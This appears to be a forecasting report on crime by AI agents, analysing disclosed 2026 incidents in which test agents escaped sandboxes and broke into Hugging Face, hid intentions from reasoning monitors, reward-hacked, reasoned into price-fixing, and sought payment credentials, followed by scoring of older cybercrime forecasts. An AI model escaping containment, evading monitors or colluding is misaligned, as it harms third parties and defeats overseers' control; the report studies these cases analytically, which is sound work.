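Lemieux and Abouzeid compared 18 such incidents with 11 families of criminological theory. They took cases made public between February and September 2026, leaving out those known only from the press and those in which a person directed the misuse. Each coded every incident separately before they settled their differences. They also rated, separately, how certain one could be that an agent had acted and why it had. For the Hugging Face break-in, the first rating is high and the second is medium. They describe the study as a test of whether the theories are plausible for agents, and don't claim to show what caused the incidents.

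| Theory | Explanation of human crime | Fit with the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Routine activity theory | An offender finds a target with no capable guardian | Good: nobody who could have stopped the Hugging Face attack did so |
| Differential opportunity | Rule-breakers also need access to illegal means | Good: agents found exposed passwords or unprotected accounts |
| Organisational deviance | Organisations drift into rule-breaking through decisions that each look reasonable | Good: OpenAI staff saw problems in late May, and tests continued after a partial fix |
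| Strain theory | People cheat when honest means don't reach the goal | Partial: much of the cheating concerned unsolved tasks, but some agents cheated on tasks they could have solved |
| Social learning | People pick up techniques and justifications from those close to them | Partial: agents passed on techniques, but their shared training may explain the similar justifications |
| Classical deterrence | Fear of punishment holds people back | Poor: no agent appears to have expected a sanction |
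| Social control | Ties to family, work and community hold people back | Poor: agents have no such ties |
| Self-control theory | Offenders are impulsive and short-sighted | Poor: Anthropic's agents worked for 10 to 34 hours |

The theories that fit are mostly about settings and do not depend on an offender's state of mind, so a forecaster can use them without deciding whether software has desires. The theories that failed rely on feelings or relationships. One of them is general strain theory, a later version of strain theory in which anger and frustration lead to crime.

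Forecasters can usefully ask what agents can reach, how hard their tasks are and who is watching them. According to OpenAI, the system that now monitors agents' reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running at the time. Lemieux and Abouzeid find similar gaps among the other controllers. The agents got out through the software store they used to communicate, and Hugging Face's security system detected the attack but didn't alert the staff on call.

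The good fits are weaker evidence than they appear, because with 11 families of theory and 18 incidents some were bound to match, and nobody had used any of the theories to predict the incidents. Engineers have another explanation, reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way its work is scored. Lemieux and Abouzeid concede that reward hacking explains much of the evidence at least as well as strain theory does. They think criminology adds a list of people outside the developer who could have prevented the harm.

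When researchers penalised AI models for writing down bad intentions, the models hid the intentions and kept misbehaving. Drug dealers who learn to recognise undercover police similarly tend to change how they sell rather than stop selling. This is one of the weaker analogies, but it may matter most for anyone counting incidents, because a fall in disclosed incidents after 2026 could mean either that agents are behaving better or that developers have taught them to leave fewer traces.

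These cases can't show how common the behaviour is, because they include only disclosed incidents and no agents that met the same temptations and behaved. Only AISI published the total number of runs. OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its reports. Transluce found agent activity of this kind from March in public records that OpenAI didn't control; the earliest previously known activity was from May. Only one case involves an agent already in public use. It published an article attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code, but it isn't certain how much of that was the agent's own doing.

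### Who is guilty when nobody meant it

A criminal conviction normally requires a forbidden act, done voluntarily, and a guilty mind, such as intending the act or knowing that it will happen. King, Aggarwal and colleagues explain in *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (2019) how an agent can separate the act from the mind. The software performs the act, and lawyers disagree about whether software can do anything voluntarily. The mind in question is a person's, and that person may neither have intended the act nor known that it would happen.

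Where a person did intend the crime, the rule about innocent agents makes whoever uses an unknowing instrument the offender. It should cover a man who orders his AI agent to empty a stranger's bank account, and it probably covers him even if the agent empties the wrong one. In the poisoned apple case, the court convicted the husband although he had meant to kill his wife and the poison killed his child.

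The rule fails when no one had a criminal purpose. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted a break-in at Hugging Face, so no one is in the husband's position. England's basic hacking offence, in the Computer Misuse Act 1990, applies to a person who means to get into a computer and knows he has no permission. No person fits that description if an agent gets in while its developers are asleep.

Courts have dealt with unintended damage by software before. In 1988 Robert Morris, an American graduate student, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. He meant it to spread quietly, but it copied itself far too often and halted thousands of machines. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He appealed, arguing that he had not intended the damage, but in 1991 the appeal court ruled that the prosecution had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised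 access. The law therefore covered the accidental damage he caused, but in the 2026 incidents no person intended any unauthorised access.

Lawyers have proposed several ways to close the gap. In 2010 the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy suggested holding developers and users liable for crimes that were a natural and probable consequence of their actions, even if they didn't know about them, which amounts to punishing negligence. Legislators could also drop the fault requirement, as they often have for defective products. King and colleagues report two objections to weakening the requirement. Criminal law exists largely to assign blame, which makes little sense without fault. A compromise sentence may also be too light for the victim of a serious crime and still unfair to a defendant who did nothing obviously wrong.

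Present rules give people a reason not to know what their system is doing, because ignorance makes it easier to deny liability. Köbis and colleagues found that most people cheated when they could set a goal and leave the method to a program. Someone who tells an agent to make as much money as possible, and then deliberately avoids checking how it does so, might receive the proceeds of fraud without having the guilty mind that the crime requires. Prosecutors could argue wilful blindness, but they would have to prove that the person suspected something. Forecasters should expect some offenders to notice this, so some harm that no person ordered may still be harm that someone hoped for.

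The legal gap should narrow as incidents accumulate. In June 2026 a developer could perhaps say that it hadn't expected agents in a test to attack another company. After that summer the excuse is much weaker. Where a law punishes recklessness, meaning that someone knew of a risk and unreasonably took it, repeating the mistake might be enough to convict. The forecast probability of a prosecution should therefore rise over time, even if agents' behaviour stays the same.

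### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. The suit is civil, so he doesn't have to prove a guilty mind. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta argues that the company misled the public about safety and that its practices are a "public nuisance". He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky practices. Older lawsuits from at least eight states instead concern harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users.

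The suit depends on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment despite knowing they were dangerous, and ignored or missed signs that agents had got out. The complaint attributes the act to the company itself, calling it "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". It also states that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

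These are one side's allegations, and no court has tested them yet. Even if California won on every claim, the case would produce no criminal convictions. A question about whether a court will hold a developer responsible for its agents' unsanctioned actions could therefore resolve "yes" while one about a conviction resolves "no". If the figure of 80 is right, most losses of control never became widely known, and many may have been trivial.

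### Prices that rise without an agreement

Two shops sell the same kettle, which costs them $8. Together they have 100 customers a day, who buy from whichever shop is cheaper and split evenly if the prices match. When both charge $10, each shop sells 50 kettles and makes a profit of $100 a day. Each shop lets a program set its price by trying different prices and repeating whichever earned the most.

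One shop's program cuts its price to $9.50, and the shop gets all 100 customers and makes $150. The next day the rival's program cuts its price too, and the two settle at $9, with each shop making $50 a day. Compared with staying at $10, the first shop gains $50 on the first day and loses $50 every day after that until prices recover, so by the third day it is worse off. After enough such episodes, both programs may learn to stay at $10, even though they have never exchanged messages and their owners have asked only for profit.

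Economists have shown in controlled experiments that pricing software can keep prices high without any agreement between sellers. They used simple learning programs at first and, more recently, language models. These experiments are the only entry in Lemieux and Abouzeid's list with high confidence about the cause. High prices at German petrol stations suggest that this also happens outside the laboratory. Customers lose as much as they would to a cartel, but the offence of price-fixing requires an agreement. In 2015 an American who sold posters on Amazon pleaded guilty to price-fixing by algorithm. This was a crime because he had agreed with other sellers to use the software that way.

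King and colleagues describe a similar problem in financial markets. In a simulated market, a trading program that learned by trial and error discovered "spoofing", which means placing orders with no intention of carrying them out, to mislead other traders. The program tried false orders at random and repeated them because they were profitable. Market manipulation requires an intention to deceive. A trader who did this would be breaking the law, but a program can make the same trades without anyone intending to deceive. Intent is no longer missing once the owner understands where the profit comes from and leaves the program running.

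Agents based on language models might change this older automated harm because they can write to each other. In a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and then reasoned its way into doing it. If two firms' agents exchanged messages and settled on a price, investigators would have what looks very much like an agreement, although no person at either firm had made one. A judge might well decide that each firm had agreed through its agent. Such a case would be easier to prosecute than silent collusion, and would be a better candidate for a forecast.

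### Agents that outlast their owners

Suppose a man sets up an agent to earn money online, gives it a cryptocurrency wallet and lets it rent the computers it runs on. Then he dies. The agent can keep running as long as it earns more than it spends. If it turns to fraud, nobody ordered the fraud or benefits from it, and the police have nobody to arrest.

The arithmetic is the same as for any other fraud, with the agent's running costs added. Suppose the computer costs $48 a day and each attempt at fraud brings in $1 on average, after all other expenses. The agent needs 48 attempts a day to break even. If it manages 500, it has $452 left over, which would be enough to run nine more copies for a day. The copies could do the same until potential victims became wary or somebody cut off the supply of computers.

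Computer worms can keep spreading after their makers abandon them. Conficker, released in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of computers years after anyone had a use for it. A worm needs no money to keep running, because it uses other people's machines. WannaCry, which spread around the world in 2017, demanded ransoms but could not spend the payments. It also behaved the same way on every machine, and a security researcher halted most of the outbreak by registering a single web address. An autonomous AI agent could spend the money it took and try another method when one stopped working.

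In other respects an agent is easier to stop than a worm. It needs a powerful computer, so a hosting company can switch it off, and if it uses a commercial model, the developer can close the account. Getting a bank account or a phone number also tends to require passing identity checks. Mythos 5 ran into this obstacle during its incident, when it needed a phone number to register an email address. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy one, but failed. This is the closest the 2026 incidents come to this scenario, but the model sought the money for its exercise, not its own upkeep. None of the 18 incidents involves an agent that paid its own running costs.

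A self-funding agent that stole would be a new opportunity by nearly any test, since it would have no handler and nobody could be convicted under the unknowing-instrument rule. But the agent would have to earn steadily, cash out, rent computers without a verified identity and avoid attention for months. A forecaster should also distinguish an orphaned agent from one whose owner is hiding. The two would look the same from outside, but a hidden owner is much more likely, because somebody is still collecting the money.

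### Crime or accident?

One reason to forecast these acts as crimes is their effect on victims. Hugging Face had to clean up after an intruder that moved through its servers for days, and whether anyone had ordered the intrusion made little difference to that work. The same protections also apply, since a maintainer who refuses suspicious code is as useful against an agent in a test as against a criminal. Another reason is that new crimes often begin as behaviour that no law covers, as unauthorised access did in the 1960s.

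The opposite answer is that these were industrial accidents. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, which sounds much more like a safety lapse than a burglary. Accidents and crimes have different causes and remedies. Criminals respond to profit and the risk of arrest, whereas the number of accidents depends on how many risky tests companies run and how carefully they run them. Counting both together would muddle the statistics and might lead police to handle problems that safety engineers should.

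Each answer fits part of the forecaster's task. The forecaster can follow criminal law in wording the question, using the same "if a human had done it" test as SB 53. The estimate should follow accident research, which starts from how many times something could go wrong and in what share of those cases it does. The forecast then lists unsanctioned acts separately from frauds and thefts that somebody planned.

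How often agents take unsanctioned actions is very uncertain. AISI found them in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. Anthropic's three July incidents involved six of the roughly 141,000 runs it searched, or one in 23,500. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000, mostly because AISI counted runs of a single difficult exercise with internet access, while Anthropic counted every run in which it thought access was possible. Neither rate applies to agents doing everyday tasks such as booking flights.

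## How forecasts of internet crime for 2020 turned out

Two public forecasts of crime in 2020 can now be checked, which helps in judging how far to trust new lists of candidate crimes. A British government panel published one in 2000, and an industry group working with Europol, the European Union's police agency, published the other in 2013. A little under half of the crimes and trends they described became common, and nearly all of those were old crimes in a new form. Both forecasts missed one of the worst internet crimes of 2020, ransomware, which is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

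### A government panel and a police project

The British government set up the Foresight Crime Prevention Panel in April 1999 to consider how science and society might change crime over the next 20 years, according to Hansard (2002), the record of Parliament. The panel published its first findings in March 2000 in a discussion paper, *Just Around the Corner*, according to *Crime, technology and the future* (Davis and Pease, 2001). Its final report, *Turning the Corner*, followed in December.

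The panel relied heavily on a Delphi exercise, in which experts answer questionnaires in several rounds. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Predicting Crime*, a review of crime forecasts, 80 experts from policing, insurance, science and computing filled in two questionnaires. One question asked how likely it was that "some companies" would defraud customers while selling goods over the internet. Even one dishonest company would make the answer yes, so the experts could hardly get it wrong. They also chose from five phrases ranging from "definitely not" to "definitely" instead of giving percentages, so we can't calculate a Brier score for their forecasts.

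The Independent's *Robocop crimes spell end for Inspector Morse* reported the panel's main expectations. By 2020, offenders would commit most profitable crimes electronically, thieves would steal identities, and an "empowered small agent" would do damage that had once taken a gang. Here "agent" means a person, possibly a retired one with free time. The panel also expected detectives to retrieve memories from murder victims.

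The paper also contained short stories about life in 2020. In one, retold in The Independent's *Britain 2020?*, cash has been gone since 2009, and a robber sprays herself with cheap scent to confuse the police's odour detectors and empties her victim's smart card with a "credit siphon". In a mailing-list post, *Re: UK govt 'Foresight' on 2020* (2000), a reader who had found the full report noted that it contained two scenarios. The press had described the grim one, and the other was much more cheerful.

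The later forecast, ICSPA's *Project 2020*, came from the International Cyber Security Protection Alliance, an industry body, and Europol's cybercrime centre. Its authors used the scenario method, in which forecasters write detailed stories about a possible future and look for what could go wrong in them. They worked in five steps:

- The security company Trend Micro summarised industry reports to give a picture of the threats in 2012.
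- A team at Europol read scientific abstracts and other public material about new technologies, and two workshops added ideas.
- The team mapped how these developments depended on one another, and marked the criminal opportunities and weak points.
- They wrote stories about a young shopper called Kinuko, two companies and an invented country called South Sylvania.
- A panel of experts from governments, industry and universities reviewed the drafts.

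The result included a list of 17 criminal activities that might be "more apparent" by 2020, which is what a scorer can check.

### The scoring rule

Each forecast gets one of four verdicts, based on events up to the end of 2020.

- Happened widely: offenders did it so often that police or security companies dealt with it routinely. For a forecast about a trend, the trend went that way.
- Happened rarely: at least one real case came to light, but such cases stayed unusual.
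- Did not happen: there is no known real case. Laboratory demonstrations don't count.
- Too vague: two fair-minded people could look at the same events and disagree.

Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a study of forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, found that many were too imprecise to judge. It also describes a more careful way of scoring than the one used here. A researcher called Albright had eight experts independently rate 100 old technology forecasts on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and he counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better. The verdicts in the two tables here are one person's judgement, and they are probably too generous, because anyone who looks for a matching case after the event tends to find one.

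The tables also use the decision table for novelty to label each crime as amplified or new, but here "new" means new since the forecast was written.

### The Foresight panel's score

Much of the evidence comes from two later works. *Project 2030* (Baines and Ferguson, 2021), the sequel to *Project 2020*, lists the main cyber threats of 2020. Johnson (2024) compares online and traditional crime in Britain.

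| Forecast for 2020 | Verdict | Evidence | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most profitable crime is electronic | Happened widely | British surveys count about as many online frauds and related offences as traditional crimes, according to Johnson | Amplified |
| Identity theft grows | Happened widely | Thieves took over phone numbers and reused stolen passwords on a large scale | Amplified |
| Lone offenders gain the power of gangs | Happened rarely | In July 2020 a 17-year-old in Florida, with a few helpers, hijacked the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama and Elon Musk | Amplified |
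| Property crime falls | Happened widely | Traditional crime fell in most countries, according to Johnson | A fall, so neither |
| Violent crime rises | Did not happen | Surveys in England and Wales show that violence fell by about half | Amplified |
| Retired people become skilled computer criminals | Did not happen | Baines and Ferguson list no such threat | Amplified |
| Crime crosses borders faster than police can adapt | Too vague | Nobody defined how fast police should adapt | None |
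| Offenders use force to get past identity checks | Happened rarely | In 2005 thieves in Malaysia cut off a driver's fingertip to start his car | Amplified |
| Police read the memories of the dead | Did not happen | No method exists | Police tool |
| DNA gives police a description of an unknown suspect | Happened rarely | Some forces used DNA to predict hair and eye colour | Police tool |

Three of the eight forecasts about crime came true on a large scale. The one about profitable crime is the most doubtful of the three, because the panel forecast profit and Johnson's figures count offences. Drug dealing still earned a great deal in 2020, and nobody measures criminal income well enough to say which kind of crime earned more.

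The forecast of falling property crime was more accurate than some statistical forecasts of the time. The Department of Justice Canada reports that property crime had been falling since the early 1990s, but that a model financed by the Home Office, the British interior ministry, predicted a rise from 1999 to 2003. Police records and surveys showed further falls in 1999 and 2000. Two other studies used the same British data, and one predicted a rise and the other a decline.

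But the panel deserves only partial credit. It expected property crime to fall because goods would carry hidden trackers, which played a small part in the decline at most. Department of Justice Canada notes that the panel also warned that expensive electronics in people's homes might attract more burglars. Because it had predicted less theft and also warned of more burglary, the panel could claim some success whatever happened.

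The Foresight Crime Prevention Panel's *Turning the Corner* (2000) forecast rising violence on the grounds that tighter control over who could use goods and buildings might cause social unrest, and that the unrest would lead to violence. Both steps sound plausible, but if each has a 50% chance of being right and they are independent, the chance that both are right is 25%. Many forecasts about AI agents have more than two steps.

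Other forecasters of the time, cited in the Canadian review, expected crime to become more organised rather than the work of a lone master criminal, and that was closer to what happened. Even the Florida teenager had help, and the security industry's predictions for 2020 included cooperation between cybercrime gangs.

The vaguer parts of the panel's work were probably more useful than its specific forecasts. In *Criminal Justice*, a 2001 UK government policy paper, ministers accepted the panel's recommendation of a national strategy on electronic crime and started work on it "as a matter of urgency". They didn't need to know about credit siphons to do this. The forecasts that failed didn't do so because people acted on them and prevented the crimes. For example, nobody ran a campaign to stop pensioners from hacking.

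### *Project 2020*'s score

Several of the 17 activities involve botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that a criminal controls remotely, or bulletproof hosting, in which a company rents out computers and ignores police complaints.

| Activity expected by 2020 | Verdict | Evidence | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market for devices that scramble mood recognition and contactless signals | Did not happen | Shops sold signal-blocking card sleeves legally, but no criminal market is known | New |
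| Floods of traffic sent from cloud computers | Happened widely | Attackers rented or hijacked cloud servers to knock websites offline | Amplified |
| Botnets move from people's devices to the cloud | Happened rarely | Criminals hijacked some cloud accounts, but botnets still ran mostly on PCs, cameras and routers | Amplified |
| Mature market for stolen virtual items | Happened widely | In 2015 the games company Valve counted about 77,000 hijacked accounts a month | Amplified |
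| Distributed bulletproof hosting | Happened widely | Baines and Ferguson list it for 2020 | Amplified |
| Physical attacks on data centres and exchanges | Happened rarely | A bomb outside a telephone exchange in Nashville cut services in December 2020 | Amplified |
| Electronic attacks on critical infrastructure | Happened widely | Hackers cut power in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and ransomware repeatedly disrupted hospitals | Amplified |
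| Theft and faking of tiny payments | Happened widely | Fraudsters' software faked clicks on adverts, each worth very little | Amplified |
| Tricks that defeat biometric checks | Happened rarely | A Chinese court convicted men who had fooled face checks with doctored photographs | New |
| Online violence against individuals, and "malware for humans" | Happened rarely | A hoax call after a quarrel over an online game led police to kill a man in Kansas in 2017; no infected implants are known | Amplified |
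| Cyber gang wars | Too vague | Some malicious programs deleted their rivals, which may or may not be a war | None |
| Advanced criminal intelligence gathering | Too vague | Criminals already sorted stolen data in 2012, and "advanced" has no threshold | None |
| Targeted identity theft and avatar hijack | Happened widely | Thieves persuaded phone companies to transfer victims' numbers to them, which is called SIM swapping | Amplified |
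| Sophisticated manipulation of reputations | Happened widely | Baines and Ferguson list influence operations for 2020 | Amplified |
| Misuse of augmented reality in attacks and frauds | Happened rarely | Robbers in Missouri used the phone game Pokémon Go to lure victims in 2016 | Amplified |
| Criminal misuse of drones and robots | Happened widely | Gangs flew drugs and phones into prisons | New |
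| Hacks of connected devices with physical effects | Happened rarely | An attack in 2016 knocked out the heating in two Finnish blocks of flats | New |

Eight of the 17 activities happened widely, six happened rarely, one did not happen and two were too vague to judge. The list did better than the panel's, but it was written about seven years ahead instead of 20. Its authors also wrote that the vast majority of the threats already existed in some form in 2012.

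The weaker forecasts mostly concerned crimes against products that hardly anyone owned in 2020. In ICSPA's stories, Kinuko wears contact lenses that display information over whatever she is looking at, her service provider can recognise her mood, and some gamers have implants. ICSPA admitted that this pace of adoption might be ambitious and said it had chosen it deliberately, partly to make the stories richer. According to routine activity theory, a crime can't become common without suitable targets, so a forecaster should check how many people will have the target before considering how clever the attack is.

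With the panel's eight forecasts, the total is 25. Eleven of them (44%) happened widely, eight (32%) happened rarely, three (12%) did not happen and three (12%) were too vague to judge. Luu, a programmer who graded well-known predictors, put the inventor Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, but the figures aren't really comparable, because it is harder to be right about a precise claim with a date than about "sophisticated reputation manipulation".

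### What the forecasters missed

The share of forecasts that came true measures false alarms but not threats that nobody forecast. A forecaster who predicted only that phishing would continue would score 100%. So forecasters also need to know what share of 2020's main threats somebody had forecast.

Baines and Ferguson's lists make it possible to check the forecasts in *Project 2020*. They drew on 2020 reports from Europol, Interpol and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and on the predictions of nine security companies. With overlaps removed, the lists contain 29 threats and methods of attack. Baines also wrote *Project 2020*, so she helped compile the lists used to judge her own earlier work, but the entries came from other organisations.

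| Where the threat appears in *Project 2020* | Number | Threats |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 17 activities | 7 (24%) | Floods of traffic, botnets, physical damage, influence operations, attacks on connected devices, hijacked computing power, SIM swapping |
| Only in the stories or the summary of threats in 2012 | 11 (38%) | Phishing, spying, large data losses, leaks of personal information, data-stealing programs, malicious apps, web exploits, attacks on cash machines, attacks through suppliers, tampering with automated business processes, criminal services for hire |
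| Nowhere | 11 (38%) | Ransomware, business email fraud, reuse of stolen passwords, phishing by text message, remote-control programs, dishonest insiders, infected USB sticks sent by post, fake web domains, attacks on databases, attacks on the links between programs, attacks on AI systems |

The list of activities therefore covered about a quarter of the main threats, and the whole document covered 62%. Another scorer could count two or three more or fewer. The count also treats every threat as equally important, which makes the forecast look better than it was. In business email fraud, a criminal poses as a boss or supplier and asks for a payment. Americans reported losing about $1.8 billion to it in 2020, more than 40% of all the losses in the FBI's complaint figures for that year. A forecast could cover the other 28 threats and still miss the costliest item in those figures.

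This measure doesn't work for the Foresight panel, because its forecast that electronic crime would grow covers nearly all 29 threats without identifying any of them. A forecaster can raise either score by writing more broadly, so scorers should check how specific the entries are before comparing two forecasts.

Ransomware is the most instructive miss, because it already existed. In 1989 an American biologist mailed some 20,000 infected floppy disks that hid users' files and demanded $189, payable to a post office box in Panama. In early 2013 Spanish police, working with Europol, arrested a gang whose software locked people's screens and demanded a fake police fine. Yet the white paper doesn't mention ransomware, although it lists data destruction as a threat and describes a world in which virtual currencies have been popular for years. Later in 2013 a program called CryptoLocker combined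 strong encryption with payment in bitcoin. In 2020 Trend Micro found 127 new families of ransomware, 34% more than in 2019, according to ITPro's *Cyber security firm saw attacks rise by 20% during 2020*.

Bitcoin let extortionists collect money without a bank that could reverse the payment or identify them. Herley's argument that cashing out limits crime would have pointed a forecaster in the right direction, since the crime already worked technically but lacked a way to collect the money. Someone forecasting similar changes from AI agents might list crimes that fail today at a single step and watch for anything that removes that step.

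Forecasters did somewhat better on cryptocurrency crime, though only on theft. In the South Sylvania story, hackers steal millions of units of a planned global currency called the Ochip, which delays its launch. Hackers did steal huge sums from real exchanges, including about $530 million from Coincheck in Japan in 2018. The forecast also included attacks on digital currency in general, but not criminals using such currencies to collect ransoms. According to the Canadian review, some writers around 2000 came closer to this because they feared that criminals would launder money by sending electronic cash to accounts all over the world.

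In *Project 2020*, only the entry on targeted identity theft resembles business email fraud, and the match is loose. The document also mentions that tricking employees would remain an effective way to gain access. Neither point would have led a company to tell its accountants to phone suppliers before paying an unfamiliar invoice. The fraud needed no new technology, which may be why people looking for the effects of new technology overlooked it.

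*Project 2030* sorts threats into eight categories, and two of them, extortion and influence operations, have no counterpart among the seven in *Project 2020*. Forecasters tend to add threats that surprised them last time. Baines and Ferguson also tested their assumptions more carefully for *Project 2030*, by asking 101 specialists whether each of 32 statements about 2030 was too ambitious, about right or not ambitious enough. 54% agreed that countries would attack each other's computers by mistake, with no human involved. No country is known to have done so, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked a company without anyone telling them to.

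### How many of the crimes were new

Of the 25 forecasts, 21 describe a crime specific enough to label. Three of the others are too vague, and the fourth is of a fall in property crime.

| Kind of crime | Happened widely | Happened rarely | Did not happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified | 9 | 6 | 2 | 17 |
| New | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Ten of these crimes became common, and all but one, the misuse of drones, were amplified versions of old crimes. A drone can hover outside a prison cell window, bypassing the wall and the gate searches that would stop a visitor with a parcel. New crimes therefore made up one in ten of the successful forecasts, or three in 18 (17%) if rare cases count as successes.

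Forecasters will more often need a different number, the chance that a forecast of a new crime comes true. One of the four new crimes became common (25%), compared with nine of the 17 amplified crimes (53%).

With samples this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 40% for one success in ten, and from about 5% to 70% for one in four. Relabelling a single entry would also change the results a lot. If a scorer counted flying drugs into a prison as ordinary smuggling, the number of new crimes that became common would fall to zero. The figures apply only to crimes that a team of experts picked as worth listing. Someone who generates 220 combinations from a table of causes should expect a much smaller share to come true.

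The list of 29 threats supports the low rate. Attacks on AI systems look new since 2012. Hijacking other people's computers to create cryptocurrency may also be new, though it resembles older thefts of computer time. The other 27 threats existed when the white paper came out, so one or two of the 29 (3% or 7%) were new.

*The future of netcrime now* (Morris, 2004) reports that a 2004 British expert panel, looking two to five years ahead, also sorted its expectations into new forms of old crimes, such as fraud, and an increasing threat from "new crimes" such as viruses and hacking. Viruses and hacking were both well over a decade old by then. Experts who say they expect new crimes may mean recent ones that are growing, so forecasters who use their estimates should check what they mean by "new".

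### Are scenarios predictions?

There is a fair objection to scoring *Project 2020* this way. ICSPA states that the scenarios are not predictions of a single future and that their events are meant to be plausible in some parts of the world, not inevitable everywhere. The Canadian review also separates scenarios from forecasts, since scenarios show how events might develop under certain assumptions. On this view, a scenario is not wrong just because it didn't come true.

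Fourteen of the 17 activities (82%) pass if the standard is "plausible in some parts of the world", because one real case anywhere should then count as a success. But almost any crime that specialists can imagine will happen somewhere in seven years, so a list that meets this standard does little to help a planner decide what to protect.

The organisations behind the project haven't kept to the distinction either. On its page about the sequel, Trend Micro calls the contents of *Project 2020* "predictions" and says they were accurate enough to show that people can anticipate how cybercrime will develop. The same page advertises the company's security products. An assessment that credits the accurate scenarios as predictions should also count the ones that turned out wrong.

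The objection that the scenarios were not predictions does not apply to the measure of surprises. Drills are supposed to prepare people for what may happen, so an exercise about cybercrime in 2020 that leaves out ransomware prepares them for the wrong emergency. Baines (2024) notes in the lecture *The Next Fifty Years of Tech* that the old joke about predictions being difficult, "especially about the future", implies that they must be entirely accurate to be useful. But predictions can be useful even when they are partly wrong. The Foresight panel was wrong about odour detectors and still helped to get Britain an early strategy on electronic crime. However, a forecaster who wants a probability, and not just a reason to prepare, would first have to write resolution criteria for the scenario's events.

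### Security companies' yearly predictions

Every November and December, security companies publish predictions for the coming year. Hardly anyone scores them, though they should be excellent material for a forecaster because they are numerous and fall due within 12 months. CISO Platform's *Top Cyber Security Industry Predictions for 2020* ranks 20 companies' reports and names Trend Micro's the best for the third year running. The ranking appeared before 2020 began, so it could not take into account whether the predictions came true.

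One of Trend Micro's predictions for 2020 was that deepfakes (convincing fake audio or video made with AI) would be "the next frontier for enterprise fraud". The verdict is "happened rarely". Fraudsters had already cloned a chief executive's voice in 2019, but a report by Baines and Ferguson, which Trend Micro itself published, describes deepfakes as not yet mainstream in 2020. The prediction was reasonable but early. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues.

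Another prediction, that connected devices would become tools for espionage and extortion, is harder to judge. Trend Micro found that attacks on home networks more than tripled from 2019 to 2020. Those figures count attempts that the company's own equipment detected and don't show whether the attackers wanted to spy, extort money or add a router to a botnet.

The predictions also missed the pandemic. Armerding (2020), in *20/20 Hindsight Shows That Foresight Is Never 20/20*, spent several hours going through the industry's predictions from November 2019 and found no mention of it. Trend Micro (2020), which counted nearly 9 million Covid-related threats in the first half of the year, reasonably argued that nobody could have anticipated the pandemic. But forecasters could still have predicted the crime, because most of those threats were ordinary fraud and phishing with a topical subject line,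 and criminals have long exploited whatever people are worried about.

Some of the predictions are close to advertising. Trend Micro sells detection software, and *The New Norm*, its presentation of the same forecasts, includes the claim that "predictive and behavioral detection will be crucial" against certain attacks. This doesn't make the claim false, but the company gains if customers believe it, and nobody can say what result would have refuted it. Ekblom's point that false alarms are costly applies to the customer, who pays for the unnecessary protection. The company loses almost nothing by being wrong, because it has published a new list by the following November.

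## How AI crime forecasts made from 2018 to 2020 look in 2026

Between 2018 and 2020, shortly before anyone had built capable agents, three groups of researchers tried to foresee crimes that depend on AI. Their forecasts were mostly about crime on the internet. The easiest forecast to check came from University College London (UCL), which brought 31 specialists together in February 2019 to rank 20 possible AI crimes. It published the results in 2020 as *AI-enabled future crime*. By late 2026 eight of the 20 crimes had become common, but those ranked highest were no more likely to have done so than those ranked lowest.

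### How the workshop ranked the crimes

Fourteen of the delegates were academics, ten came from the police, defence and government, and seven came from companies. The organisers had collected examples of AI crime from research papers, news and even fiction. Over two days, groups of four to six people rated these crimes, and others they thought of themselves, on four dimensions:

- Harm to victims or society.
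- Criminal profit, meaning how far the offender gets what he wants, whether that is money, terror or someone's ruined reputation.
- Achievability, or how feasible the crime is with the technology available.
- Defeatability, or how hard the crime is to prevent, detect or make unprofitable. Despite the name, a high score means that the crime is difficult to defeat.

The delegates used a simple form of Q-sorting, a method that forces people to spread their ratings out. Each group wrote the crimes on sticky notes and placed them on a separate 16-square grid for each dimension. The grid's seven columns held 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 notes, so only one crime could go in the worst column. The organisers told delegates to judge harm as if the crime had succeeded, however unlikely that was.

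The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the groups' scores and rescaled them so that every dimension had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then calculated

severity = min(achievability + defeatability, harm + profit)

The first sum estimates whether an offender could get away with the crime, and the second estimates how bad the result would be. The table gives worked examples for three crimes, using invented numbers.

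| Crime | Achievability + defeatability | Harm + profit | Severity (the smaller sum) | All four added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored phishing | 1.1 + 0.9 = 2.0 | 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Crashing a financial market | −1.6 + 0.2 = −1.4 | 1.5 + 1.3 = 2.8 | −1.4 | 1.4 |
| AI-written fake reviews | 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 | −0.9 − 0.6 = −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.3 |

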